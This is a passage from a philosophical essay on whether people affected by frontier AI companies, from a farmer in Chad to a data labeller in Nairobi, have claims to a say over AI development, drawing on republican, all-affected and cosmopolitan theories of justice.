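The farmer may have a stronger complaint through his government. Hamilton thinks advertising and social media algorithms dominate people both as individuals and as citizens. His example of individual domination is a man who has to shop for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise. The man changes his behaviour because of a system he cannot call to account, although it may never have interfered with him. This is a rather mild form of unfreedom, and he could avoid it by buying the ring in a shop.

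The political argument is more serious. Companies and foreign governments can use these platforms to influence an election. The country holding the election may be unable to hold them to account, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond. Hamilton therefore criticises Jamie Susskind's book *The Digital Republic* for relying too much on national regulation. If Chad's government cannot hold a foreign platform to account, it cannot protect its citizens from that platform's power. The same might be true of a chatbot that many Chadians asked about politics, since the company could change the chatbot's answers overnight.

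Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that software cannot dominate people because algorithms have no will of their own. They suggest that algorithms might reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion, provided that people can challenge those who control the algorithm. Hamilton thinks their argument complements his own, although he also writes of AI itself dominating people, and he wants people to be able to hold both algorithms and their developers to account. His argument covers what a company does with a system already in use, so it gives nobody grounds to complain about when Anthropic starts training the next one.

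Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, make a more ambitious case. They give two reasons for democratic control of AI that are meant to hold whatever its results. People often defend such control by saying it would produce better results, but that defence fails if experts would do better alone.

Their first argument starts from evidence that people care about how a decision-making procedure treats them. Psychologists such as Tom Tyler have found that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if the authority listened to them and treated them with respect. This is a good reason for a company to consult the labeller in Nairobi politely. It is weaker evidence that she has a claim to be consulted, because people can value something that nobody owes them. A company could also treat her this way without giving up any power, by listening attentively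 and then doing what it already intended.

The second argument avoids this problem. It draws on Iris Marion Young's view that injustice consists mainly of domination and oppression. Young defined domination as institutional conditions that prevent people from taking part in determining their actions or the conditions of their actions. If that is unjust, people who live under conditions set by an AI company should have a part in setting them. The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on Young's definition. Pettit's worker can be free of domination once a law protects her job, while on Young's definition she also needs a part in running the workplace. Someone who doubts that outsiders should help run an AI company will therefore doubt Young's definition too.

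Wielinga and Buijsman also consider whether democratising AI could lead to epistemic exploitation, in which an institution expects disadvantaged people to do the work of explaining their situation to it. A company that invited the labeller to unpaid workshops on the harms of labelling might be exploiting her a second time.

### A failing grade

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost (2026), who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, tried to measure domination, among other things, in six existing arrangements for governing AI. He asked the same six questions about each and rated each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The question about non-domination is whether people can effectively contest the decisions that affect them. He rates an arrangement as failing on this question if they have no effective way to do so.

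None of the six was strong on this question. Rost gave the highest rating, adequate, to American regulation of medical devices that use AI, because a doctor can ignore the device's advice and a patient can seek another diagnosis. Rost rated four others as strained: algorithms used in criminal sentencing, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections and the UK's AI Security Institute. The frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments failed. The companies had written the commitments themselves, judged their own compliance and could revise them at will. Rost's main example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, which it made without consulting the people affected.

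Rost acknowledges that another analyst could disagree with his ratings, all of which he made himself using a framework he had developed. He also acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether the laboratories scored badly because their systems are so capable or because their commitments are voluntary.

Two further limits matter more for outsiders. First, Rost rated only the commitments, although the companies are also subject to contract law, negligence law and, in Europe, the AI Act. The owner in Lyon is therefore better protected than the failing grade suggests, but the farmer may not be. Second, Rost concludes that the laboratories have an "uncontrolled capacity for interference" in the lives of everyone their decisions affect. This equates affecting people with interfering with them, whereas Pettit distinguishes the two.

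His assessment is more convincing about disclosure. Courts could largely solve the problem of secret sentencing software by ordering its maker to reveal how it works, so that outside experts could examine it. But an AI laboratory could publish every safety test it runs without giving anyone outside the authority to object.

### Kolodny's objections

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In his view, people object to being another person's inferior. Pettit illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Suppose the law gives Torvald power over Nora, but he regrets having it and wishes her only good. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Torvald's attitude would be enough to solve Nora's problem, but Pettit thinks she would still need a change in the law.

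Kolodny also holds that nobody can be inferior to a collective body such as a state, only to the people who run it. If so, the owner in Lyon could not be inferior to OpenAI, though she might be inferior to an executive who could ruin her and let her know it. The farmer could not be inferior to the company or the executive, because Kolodny thinks inferiority arises only in genuine relationships. This may be right about inferiority, but it seems to leave out much of what would trouble the owner, because she would have as much reason to worry about a supplier whose executives she had never heard of.

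Kolodny also objects that republicans worry about mere possibilities. Pettit replies that "possible" can mean two things. It is possible for OpenAI to shut down a model next year, because it controls the model and knows that it does. This is a power OpenAI has now. It is also possible that some company not yet founded will one day own the only good model in the world. This is a risk, and people should worry about it only as much as it is likely.

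Pettit uses the same distinction to answer an objection that Kolodny takes up from the philosopher Thomas Simpson, that domination is everywhere. Any large enough group could overpower any individual. If everyone else in Lyon decided to ruin the software owner, they would succeed, and the police could not protect her because they would be taking part. If being able to interfere with someone is enough to dominate them, it seems that everyone is always dominated and that no institution can help.

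Pettit answers that the other residents of Lyon are not an agent. They have no common plan, and none of them knows that the others would join in. He contrasts them with the hostile, racist customers of a café, each of whom knows that the rest would back him if he taunted a newcomer or told the newcomer to leave. Those customers dominate the newcomer even if they have never discussed it.

Kolodny responds that ignorance is hardly an external constraint on a group, and that a group with such power would probably find out about it. Pettit grants that the group might find out, but says that until then domination is only likely. His answer seems right about Lyon, though it makes domination depend on what people know about one another. If three AI suppliers were each willing to refuse service to a journalist who had criticised one of them, then on Pettit's account they would start to dominate her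 as a group on the day each learned that the others would do the same. That is a strange way to become unfree, but it isn't absurd, since from that day they could use their combined power to keep her quiet.

### A check that need not be a vote

Republicans demand a check on the powerful party, which can take many forms. Pettit relies mostly on law to check power between private parties, including contract, employment and negligence law. Some laws protect people directly, and others let them protect themselves by suing, striking or leaving. A law that forbids an employer to fire a worker for her politics gives her a check on him, even though she did not elect him.

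Suitable checks for the owner in Lyon might be a notice period set by law, a right to move her data to another supplier, and an independent body that could hear her complaint and delay a shutdown. A vote would probably help her less. If every customer had one, millions of others could vote to drop a model that only a few firms needed.

Pettit thinks people need elections to control a state, which makes laws for everyone in its territory. If an AI company ever had that sort of power, republicans would have reason to demand something similar. Pettit also wants people to be able to contest particular decisions, and he proposes a test for the whole system. If the government builds a prison near someone's house, for example, she should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, not a sign that officials were hostile or indifferent to her.

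The notice to Cursor would have failed a test like this. Developers could not tell whether they were losing the models because SpaceX was likely to misuse them, because the heads of the two companies were feuding, or because OpenAI wanted more customers for Codex. An independent reviewer with access to the contract and the evidence could have told them the reason, and might well have sided with OpenAI.

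Whoever checks a company also gains power, which somebody else may need to check, as the June export order against Anthropic's models showed. Pettit's reply to a similar worry about democracy does not apply to a regulator. He argues that citizens who jointly control a government can act together only in the ways their constitution lays down, just as the rules of the road let drivers jointly avoid collisions but give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists. A regulator, however, can make new plans whenever it likes. A complaints body that can only delay a shutdown is less dangerous than a ministry that can ban a model within a day, and both should have to answer to a court.

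The farmer would struggle to use any of these checks. He has no contract to enforce, and by the time he could prove that a company had harmed him, he might be dead. Someone else would have to contest the company's decisions for him before the harm occurred. Pettit allows an individual or group to challenge a state in the people's name if the rest of the people accept, under their constitution, that the challenger may do so. The farmer shares no constitution with the people who could challenge Anthropic, so he would have no say in whether they should act for him.

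## Being affected: whether it gives a right to a say

Even if no AI company dominates the farmer in Chad, he can complain that a company's decisions may change his life and that nobody asked him about them. Under the all-affected principle, the possible effect on his life is reason enough to give him a say, even if he has no earlier tie to the company.

### Where the principle comes from

The principle goes back to a maxim in the Code of Justinian, a sixth-century collection of Roman law. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, translate it as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The original rule applied to a handful of people who held the same legal office. If a child had several guardians, all of them had to approve an act that would end the guardianship. Medieval rulers applied the maxim more widely, and Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned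 the clergy to Parliament.

In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl restated the idea for modern democracies, proposing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but saw that it had strange results. People who pay more tax are more affected by tax policy, so perhaps they should have more say over it. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to take part in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

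Dahl was writing about governments, but many later theorists also apply the principle to companies. Fung and Gray's example comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the Earth by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a giant gun. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. One of them sends soldiers to stop him.

The billionaire's position is much like that of a frontier AI company. He gives no orders to people abroad, and his own government leaves him alone. If the countries with worse storms should have a say over a government's gun, it is hard to see why they should lose it when the gun is privately owned. The comparison fails in one respect, because the storms follow from firing the gun, whereas most effects of training a model depend on what other people later do with it.

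### Goodin's argument for including everyone

Applying the principle requires knowing whom a decision affects. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that trying to determine this leads to circular reasoning.

Suppose Anthropic put its January choice to a vote of everyone affected. If it starts training, the new model may speed up one patient's treatment and help a criminal attack another patient's hospital. If it waits, neither happens yet. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Anthropic would therefore have to know the result before it could finish the list of voters, but it would need that list to hold the vote.

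Who will probably be affected by a decision depends partly on who votes on it. An electorate of people who fear AI, for example, would make a long delay much more likely. Including only the people who will probably be affected therefore does not help, and Goodin includes everyone whom the decision could affect. The list of options also depends on who votes, because different voters would have proposed different options. A choice between January and March affects fewer people than a choice that includes publishing the finished model for anyone to download. If one counts every possible effect of every option that might have been proposed, hardly anyone is left out. In principle, Goodin would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

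Comparing the options with each other removes part of the circularity. If Anthropic waits, the first patient is no worse off than before, but she is worse off than if it had trained the model. The choice affects her either way, so she can go on the list before the decision. The difficulty about the options remains, and it matters a lot for AI because the company usually sets them. A worldwide vote on whether to train in January or March would offer nothing to someone who thinks Anthropic should not build the model at all.

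Other theorists think the circle shows a limit of democracy. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes Frederick Whelan's view that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so it cannot settle who belongs to the group. Goodin avoids this problem by leaving almost nobody out. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that an ideal democracy would not limit who votes but would still limit what they vote about.

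This distinction weakens the link between Goodin's principle and a public vote on AI training. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he holds that the all-affected principle determines only who should vote on matters that should be put to a vote. Other principles determine which matters those are, including limited government, which keeps public decisions out of a private realm. Someone who accepts Goodin's view of the electorate could still think a company's training schedule belongs in that realm, though this is much less plausible if the schedule could endanger millions of people.

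Goodin's later essay also suggests a more selective test. He thinks it once made sense for people to vote with their neighbours, because neighbours had the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain interactions with one another. In Japan before American warships arrived in 1853, giving the vote to people in Japan would have included nearly everyone whom Japanese decisions affected. Now that people have such interactions across borders, he argues, voting rights should follow those interactions.

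The software owner in Lyon has a strong claim under this test because she uses an American company's model every day and her income depends on it. The farmer has a weak claim because his interactions with the company are rare, narrow and uncertain, even though one of them could kill him. Goodin admits that a single meeting with an oncologist may matter more than years of talking to neighbours, but he treats such cases as exceptions to a fairly safe generalisation. Those exceptions matter most if the worry about AI is a rare catastrophe.

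### Affected or subjected

The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a rule binds, avoids much of this difficulty. In a national election, it includes roughly the people one would expect, because a country's laws mostly bind the people who live there.

When Anthropic releases a model, its employees follow instructions and its customers accept terms of service. The release legally requires nothing of anyone else, though it may affect billions of people. The farmer therefore has no claim to a say over the release under the all-subjected principle, but he may have a strong one under the all-affected principle.

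Like a statist, a defender of the all-subjected principle can still give people influence over AI through the laws that bind them. But Chad's laws, for example, will do little to restrain a company in California.

The principle sometimes includes foreigners, even apart from Abizadeh's argument that border laws coerce them. Goodin points out in his 2024 essay that states claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, anywhere in the world. If the farmer printed dollar bills at home, he could be breaking American law, so the principle seems to entitle him to a vote on the law against counterfeiting. It would be odd to give him a vote on a law he will probably never think about but no say over a release that could spread a disease to his village.

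Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, think that even the best account of being subject to law has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. On this view, being bound by a law is one way a decision can affect someone.

One could object that an order differs from other effects. A government that forbids me to leave my house claims a right to my obedience, unlike a snowstorm that keeps me at home. This seems a good reason to give people who must obey a law an equal vote on it. But people whom a decision affects in other ways might still have a claim to a weaker form of influence.

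### Too many voters

Critics of the all-affected principle often see Goodin's conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. If eight billion people could vote on Anthropic's training schedule, each would have too little influence to notice, and most would know nothing about the question.

The principle may also include the wrong people. OpenAI could lose money if Chad passed a strict AI law, but this hardly entitles it to help write Chadian law. In *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024), Jennifer Rubenstein similarly thinks it would be regressive to give rich American companies a say in Mexican environmental policy just because the policy slightly reduced their profits. She avoids this result by counting only significant effects on people's basic interests.

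The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more basic objection. Suppose that several people want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on it. The suitors she rejects are worse off, but she has not wronged them by rejecting them or by denying them a vote. If that is right, being affected is not enough to give someone a say.

Mark Warren replies to all these objections in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) by counting only effects on a person's self-development (her chance to develop her abilities) or self-determination (her chance to govern her own life, alone and with others). Food, shelter, education and security matter a great deal to both, but missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. The more a decision affects these interests, the stronger a person's claim to influence it.

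Warren replies to Nozick that people should have a say in decisions because they should be able to govern their own lives. A vote that forced the woman in Nozick's example to marry someone would destroy the self-government that the principle is meant to protect. This defence works well for marriage, but the founders of an AI company would have trouble using it. Choosing what to build is part of governing their own lives, but other people cannot govern theirs if an engineered disease kills them.

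Ordinary business competition is a harder case for Warren. If a cheaper bakery ruins the baker across the street, the loss affects his self-development, but he does not seem to have a claim to help decide whether his rival opens. Warren could reply that the baker should have a say over the rules of trade and the support for people who lose their work. That seems right, and it would also apply to the translator in Dakar, who could demand a say over the rules under which AI companies compete with her, but not over each model they release.

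Warren's reading is loosely relational. He derives the principle from what people owe one another when their lives are interdependent, but he also counts the effects that organisations and markets have on outsiders. The farmer can therefore qualify without an earlier tie to the company.

Warren does not think that everyone who qualifies must have a vote. People can also influence decisions through lawsuits, protests, public argument, advocacy groups and the ability to leave. If no organisation exists that could respond to the people affected, he thinks somebody should create one. He cites the Paris climate agreement as a step in this direction.

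For the farmer, this might mean an international body with a representative for people in places with few doctors. He would have more influence than he has now, though still very little. Warren's reading does not determine how much influence he should have, because his interest in staying alive is as important as an interest can be, but the chance that one model release will kill him is probably tiny.

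Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as an early warning. If a decision seriously affects people who cannot influence it, someone should investigate whether they have a complaint. The decision might turn out to violate their rights, in which case they need protection more than a vote. Frontier AI clearly warrants such an investigation, but the result could still favour the company.

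### Influence in proportion to stakes

If a decision affects some people much more than others, equal votes are not the obvious way to respect them all. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects her interests, which include much more than money. It does not depend on how strongly she feels about the decision.

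Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard equal votes in a national election as a special case, in which citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Under their rule, people with no stake get no formal power. They apply the rule to companies as well as governments. They do not think employees' freedom to resign makes up for having no say, because leaving a job is often expensive.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, each with a stake of 10 in a decision that also affects 1,000,000 outsiders, each with a stake of 0.1. The employees' stakes add up to 10,000 and the outsiders' to 100,000.

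| Group | People | Stake per person | Total stake | Share of equal votes | Share of proportional influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Outsiders | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% |

Each outsider has a hundredth of an employee's influence, but the outsiders together have about 91% of the total. They can still lose if they disagree with one another. If all the employees want to start training in January, the outsiders can stop them only if more than 55% of the outsiders vote to wait. If everyone's vote counted equally, barely more than half would be enough.

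The rule can also protect a small group of outsiders from a large one. Suppose an AI company asks its customers whether to withdraw an old model. Two hundred firms depend on the model, and each has a stake of 10. A million other customers would get slightly faster service without it, and each has a stake of 0.001. The other customers would easily win an ordinary vote. Under the proportional rule, the firms would have 2,000 units of influence and the other customers 1,000, so the model would stay.

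Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that their rule shows people more respect than equality does, because equal votes let those with little to lose overrule those with a lot to lose. They also argue that it gives people more control over their own lives and, under certain assumptions, selects the best of the available options.

To prove the last point, they let I_i(x) stand for how well person i does under option x, and apply a function f that can give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Person i's weight in a vote between x and y is the size of the difference between f(I_i(x)) and f(I_i(y)). If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the votes for x add up to the total gain from x to those who support it, and the votes for y add up to the total loss from x to those who oppose it. Option x therefore wins exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) over everyone is larger than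 the sum of f(I_i(y)).

If f is the square root, for example, a farmer who would go from 1 to 4 has a stake of 1, while an engineer who would go from 100 to 103 has a stake of about 0.15. Both gain three units, but the farmer's vote counts almost seven times as much.

Because the rule ranks options by a single sum, it also avoids a problem with ordinary majority votes, which can have no stable winner. For example, one majority may prefer training in January to training in March, another may prefer March to never training, and a third may prefer never training to January.

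People who could measure stakes this precisely might still need a vote to find the best option. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people may know how much is at stake for someone without knowing which option she prefers. That is true of many local decisions. A new road matters most to the people who live beside it, but some of them may want it and others may not.

People disagree about how large the stakes in frontier AI are. If each of the million outsiders had a stake of 0.001 instead of 0.1, their share would fall from 91% to about 9%. If the decision affected all eight billion people on Earth, outsiders would have most of the influence as long as their average stake was more than about one eight-millionth of an employee's. Nobody can measure such small stakes, so whoever estimated them would in effect decide whether the company or the public was in charge. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do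 not claim that their rule is ready for use, but recommend it as a guide to how power should roughly follow stakes.

People would also have to agree on what to count. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that a complete version of the principle must specify which interests matter and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. This matters in Nozick's example of the suitors. If the woman had a stake of 10 and five suitors had a stake of 3 each, the suitors could outvote her by 15 to 10.

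Brighouse and Fleurbaey can avoid this result because they measure stakes by a theory of justice, and a good theory would probably not count the suitors' disappointment against her freedom to choose. But then the result depends mostly on which theory of justice they choose. A statist could count the farmer's interest in not catching an engineered disease but not his interest in American companies' profits, while a cosmopolitan would count both. The proportional rule cannot settle their dispute, because it divides influence only after someone has decided which interests give people a claim.

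### The call to democratise AI

Much recent writing on AI starts from the scale of the technology and skips the question of whether being affected by it gives people a right to a say. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the few corporations that develop AI with its global consequences. It is natural to conclude from this contrast that everyone should help control AI.

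Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AI should arguably be under democratic control, because it affects everyone. But they argue that this leaves open what people should govern democratically, who should have a say and how. The answers depend on why one values democracy and on what reasons there are to extend it to AI. (In separate work, they argue that technology companies currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic themselves.)

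The Nairobi data labeller's claim to a say depends on why democracy is valuable. If it is valuable because it leads to better decisions, a company should consult her about labelling, which she understands well, but perhaps not about when to train a model. If it is valuable because people should be equals under the laws they must obey, she should have a vote in Kenya. If it is valuable because people should control the conditions of their own lives, she may also have a claim to influence the company, as may the farmer and many others. Someone who values democracy for all three reasons must decide which matters most when they conflict.

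Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI" and want the public to be broadly involved, as residents might be in planning a city. They draw on the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which runs from token consultation up to real power. On this ladder, an AI company that held public meetings and ignored the results would be near the bottom.

Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) criticises the demand for this kind of participation, in which more people are more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand is weakly grounded because nothing about AI calls for this sort of legitimation. He also argues that such participation duplicates existing forms of government, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

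The resources he worries about could be large. If a million outsiders each spent two hours learning about a training decision, they would use two million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work. People with spare time could take part more easily than a labeller with two jobs, so the process might give more power to those who already have it. Himmelreich's last objection also fits the labeller quite well, because if her main problem is low pay, a better wage would help her more than a seat on a panel.

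*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same concern about the burden of participation and therefore recommends indirect democratic oversight. It adds that AI might reduce this burden by helping people deliberate and contest decisions. That would weaken the objection, although people might then depend on an AI company's product to challenge the company.

Explaining decisions to people can take much less effort than giving them a say, but it may not satisfy them. Wielinga and Buijsman, who defend democratic control of AI, describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which explaining how an algorithm divided goods among the participants did not make them think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. The participants may have valued the power to object, but Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge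 that the groups may simply have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best one.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, list eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They accept that democratisation may have drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it too early. Himmelreich does not reject democracy in AI altogether, but he wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of asking the public to take part in more decisions.

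This is a sensible proposal for people whose governments have some power over AI companies. The US citizen could benefit from a regulator that had to explain its decisions and hear objections, and the owner in Lyon from a European Commission that did the same, without either having to study training schedules. Himmelreich's claim that further participation would be redundant is most convincing for them, because their existing institutions could give them a say. It is much less convincing for the farmer, because making Chad's ministries more democratic would give him more influence over Chad's AI policy but almost none over Anthropic's next model.

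## People with no ties to the company

The farmer in Chad has a government with a seat at the UN. Simply as a person, he can claim only what he could still claim if Chad had no working government, traded with nobody and belonged to no international body. A person who will be born in 2090 is actually in much the same position, because nobody in 2026 can trade with them, govern them or hear from them.

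### Two societies that have never met

Simon Caney gives the best-known argument that ties make no difference to what people deserve from one another. He imagines a rich society and a very poor one that have never had any contact. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that the person who receives more is only luckier in where she lives, not more hard-working, gifted or needy than her counterpart in the poor society.

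*Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* quotes Caney's premise that "persons' entitlements should not be determined by factors such as their nationality or citizenship". Most egalitarians already object when a child's prospects depend on her parents' wealth, and even Nagel admits that a birthplace is just as much an accident. People also get most of their ties from where they are born, so a theory that gives people shares according to their ties largely gives them shares according to their birthplace.

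He adds that the usual arguments for rights and fair shares inside a country appeal to things that all people have, such as an interest in running their own lives. Someone who argues this way cannot consistently reserve the rights for fellow citizens. Samuel Black called this mistake "the fallacy of restricted universalism" in 1991. The criticism is fair to much political philosophy, but it doesn't obviously apply to Blake or Nagel, whose arguments for equality depend on a kind of coercion or authority that only people under the same state share.

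Charles Beitz came to agree that justice does not depend on cooperation. In 1979 he had tried to show that world trade was a cooperative scheme, which left him open to Barry's reply about the Beaker Folk. Beitz (1983), in *Cosmopolitan ideals and national sentiment*, dropped this argument and held instead that Rawls's veil of ignorance should cover everyone who can act from a sense of justice and can form and pursue an idea of a good life. The farmer has both abilities whether or not Chad trades with anyone, so Beitz no longer needed a claim about trade to include him.

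Principles of distributive justice can include all persons without a world government. Caney calls the claim that they do include all persons juridical cosmopolitanism, and distinguishes it from political cosmopolitanism, which concerns institutions. He prefers a global principle of equal opportunity to one of equal resources. Under equal opportunity, the farmer's daughter should have prospects as good as those of an equally able and willing girl in California. So if AI tutors and AI medicine greatly improve the Californian's prospects, the farmer's daughter has a claim to something comparable.

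A say over development decisions is harder to derive from Caney's argument. His point about consistency gives the farmer any claim the US citizen has simply as a person. But she has no vote on whether Anthropic starts training in January, so he gets none either. He does get a claim not to be excluded because of his nationality, so if an international body ever gave the public some control over frontier AI, being Chadian would be no reason to leave him out. The same premise counts against the June export order, which barred people from Fable 5 by nationality, unless nationality was a good guide to who was dangerous.

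### Bad luck and unfairness

A relational theorist can grant that the richer person in Caney's example did nothing to deserve more, but deny that she therefore owes the other person anything. Suppose one fishing village lies beside a better bay than another village on a distant coast. The first village's people did not earn the extra fish, but nobody has divided the fish unfairly. On this view, unfairness requires a person or a set of rules that divides things up, and two societies without contact share neither.

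The example also combines poverty with inequality. Duties of humanity already explain why people in an extremely poor society have a complaint if a rich one could help them and doesn't. Suppose instead that the poorer society lived about as well as Portugal does now, and the richer one four times better. Caney's argument implies that this is unfair too, but many people will be much less sure of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, comparatively few people value equal shares for their own sake, and most value them because they stop people who live together from dominating or marginalising one another.

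Another objection, from David Miller, is that if it is always arbitrary to treat people differently because of things they did not choose, then a hospital should treat the sick and the healthy alike, since people don't usually choose to be ill. Carl Knight, in *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism*, replies that cosmopolitans should object to arbitrary disadvantage, not to different treatment. Illness is a disadvantage, so giving sick people more care reduces the unfairness. This answers Miller and also helps with the fishing villages, because a disadvantage can exist without anyone having assigned it. But it leaves open who has wronged the people in the poorer village, and they have a claim only if somebody owes them something.

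Kok-Chor Tan answers that states ask outsiders to respect their borders and sovereignty, so outsiders can reasonably reject a global order that also turns the luck of birth into an advantage for some people. This is a good argument for the farmer in his actual situation, since other people expect him to stay out of California unless he has a visa. But it depends on his being subject to rules, which is arguably a weak tie, so it would not cover Caney's two societies. Pablo Gilabert argues, without relying on such rules, that people have reason to reject any conception of global distribution that gives them less access to important advantages than it gives others.

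Culp (2016), in *Critical Remarks on Simon Caney's Humanity-Centered Approach to Global Justice*, questions Caney's method. Caney tries to justify principles without looking at the practices they will govern, but he also endorses reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Culp argues that Caney cannot do both, because reflective equilibrium does not allow a clean separation between justifying a principle and applying it. If Culp is right, Caney's conclusion could still be true, but a judgement about imaginary societies would have no special authority over judgements about real states and trade.

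If the relational reply succeeds, the farmer is owed only the duties of humanity that Nagel thinks are owed to every foreigner, and has no claim to equal shares or to a say in the January decision.

### A life with dignity

A standard of justice can require more than bare survival but less than equal shares. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, use the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. Income is a poor guide to this, because a person who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than her neighbour to get to work. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and thinks a life with dignity requires a threshold level of each. Sahebi and Formosa argue that AI puts significant downward pressure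 on several elements of well-being worldwide, which makes these thresholds harder to reach.

The farmer has a claim to reach the thresholds because he is human, so the standard requires no tie to the company. Much of Sahebi and Formosa's case does involve ties, though. They discuss mining for the minerals in AI hardware, and the low pay and trauma of some AI workers. They defend their focus on the distribution of goods partly by pointing to the burdens that poorer countries carry in the supply chain. As background, they cite an estimate by Hickel and colleagues that the world economy drained $242 trillion from low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2015. These points are relevant to the labeller in Nairobi, but not to the farmer, who sells nothing to AI companies. Their points about malicious uses of AI, and about people who miss out on its benefits because of the language they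 speak, do apply to him.

Nussbaum also proposes ten principles for the global order. One is that multinational companies are responsible for promoting capabilities in the regions where they operate. If no AI company operates in Chad, the farmer has to rely on other principles, such as the one that prosperous countries should give a substantial part of their GDP to poorer ones.

The capabilities approach still gives him more than the relational reply does. If an AI model were the cheapest way to bring his child's health up to the threshold, he could claim access to it even if she were not dying. Once his family had reached every threshold, the approach would give him no grounds to complain that Californians had much better models. He might try to claim a say in the company's decisions by appealing to control over one's environment, which for Nussbaum includes taking part in the political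 choices that govern one's life. But he would first have to show that a company's training schedule is such a choice, and a defender of the all-subjected principle would deny it.

### People an action takes for granted

In *Bounds of Justice*, Onora O'Neill works out who has moral standing by asking whose agency a person takes for granted when acting, rather than by starting from a list of features that confer standing. A man who fits a burglar alarm assumes that people nearby can plan a burglary, recognise an alarm and decide to leave. Having assumed this, he cannot consistently regard them as mere objects when the question is what he may do to them. O'Neill concludes that we owe ethical consideration to everyone whose agency we assume when we act.

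An AI company assumes that many strangers exist. When it tests whether a model could help someone spread a disease, it assumes that some people could misuse the model and others could catch the disease. When Amodei predicts cures for most major diseases, he assumes there will be patients, and the farmer could be one of them. It would be inconsistent for Anthropic to count him among the people who make AI worth building and then disregard him when deciding how to build it. A company could not avoid this inconsistency by refusing to think about strangers, because what matters is what its actions rely on. If it published a dangerous model without any tests, it would still be relying on the existence of many people able to use it.

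On this middle view, the company must be able to affect the farmer, but the two don't need to share an institution or a history. O'Neill would give no claim to people if nobody's actions affect them or assume they exist, as with the Atlanteans before their island surfaced.

Being owed consideration does not by itself entitle a person to anything in particular. O'Neill argues that justice forbids people to build their lives or institutions on injuring others, because not everyone could adopt such a principle, so the farmer can claim protection from injury. O'Neill is more sceptical of universal rights to goods such as medicine, since nobody in particular has to provide them until institutions assign the work. She also thinks that reasoning has no authority over people who could not follow it. If Anthropic wants the farmer to accept its choice in January, it seems to owe him reasons he could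 follow, but not a vote.

R. Jay Wallace's *The Moral Nexus* (2019) defends relational morality, the idea that moral duties are owed to someone. These duties don't require an earlier relationship. Suppose a woman driving through a town she has never visited comes up behind a cyclist. She owes it to him not to run him over, and his claim comes from his interest in staying alive. If she carelessly hits him, he can resent it and demand an apology in a way that an onlooker cannot.

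On Wallace's view, a company that carelessly helped a stranger to make a disease would wrong the farmer if he caught it. He could demand care beforehand and an explanation and redress afterwards. He differs from the cyclist in that the company cannot pick him out from among billions of people, but it can know that there are people like him. (How small a danger can be and still wrong him is a separate problem.)

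None of this implies that everyone is owed an equal share. Caney could accept Wallace's account of duties, and so could a statist who thinks we owe foreigners only duties of humanity. But a statist who accepted it could no longer treat those duties as a kind of charity that nobody in Chad has standing to demand.

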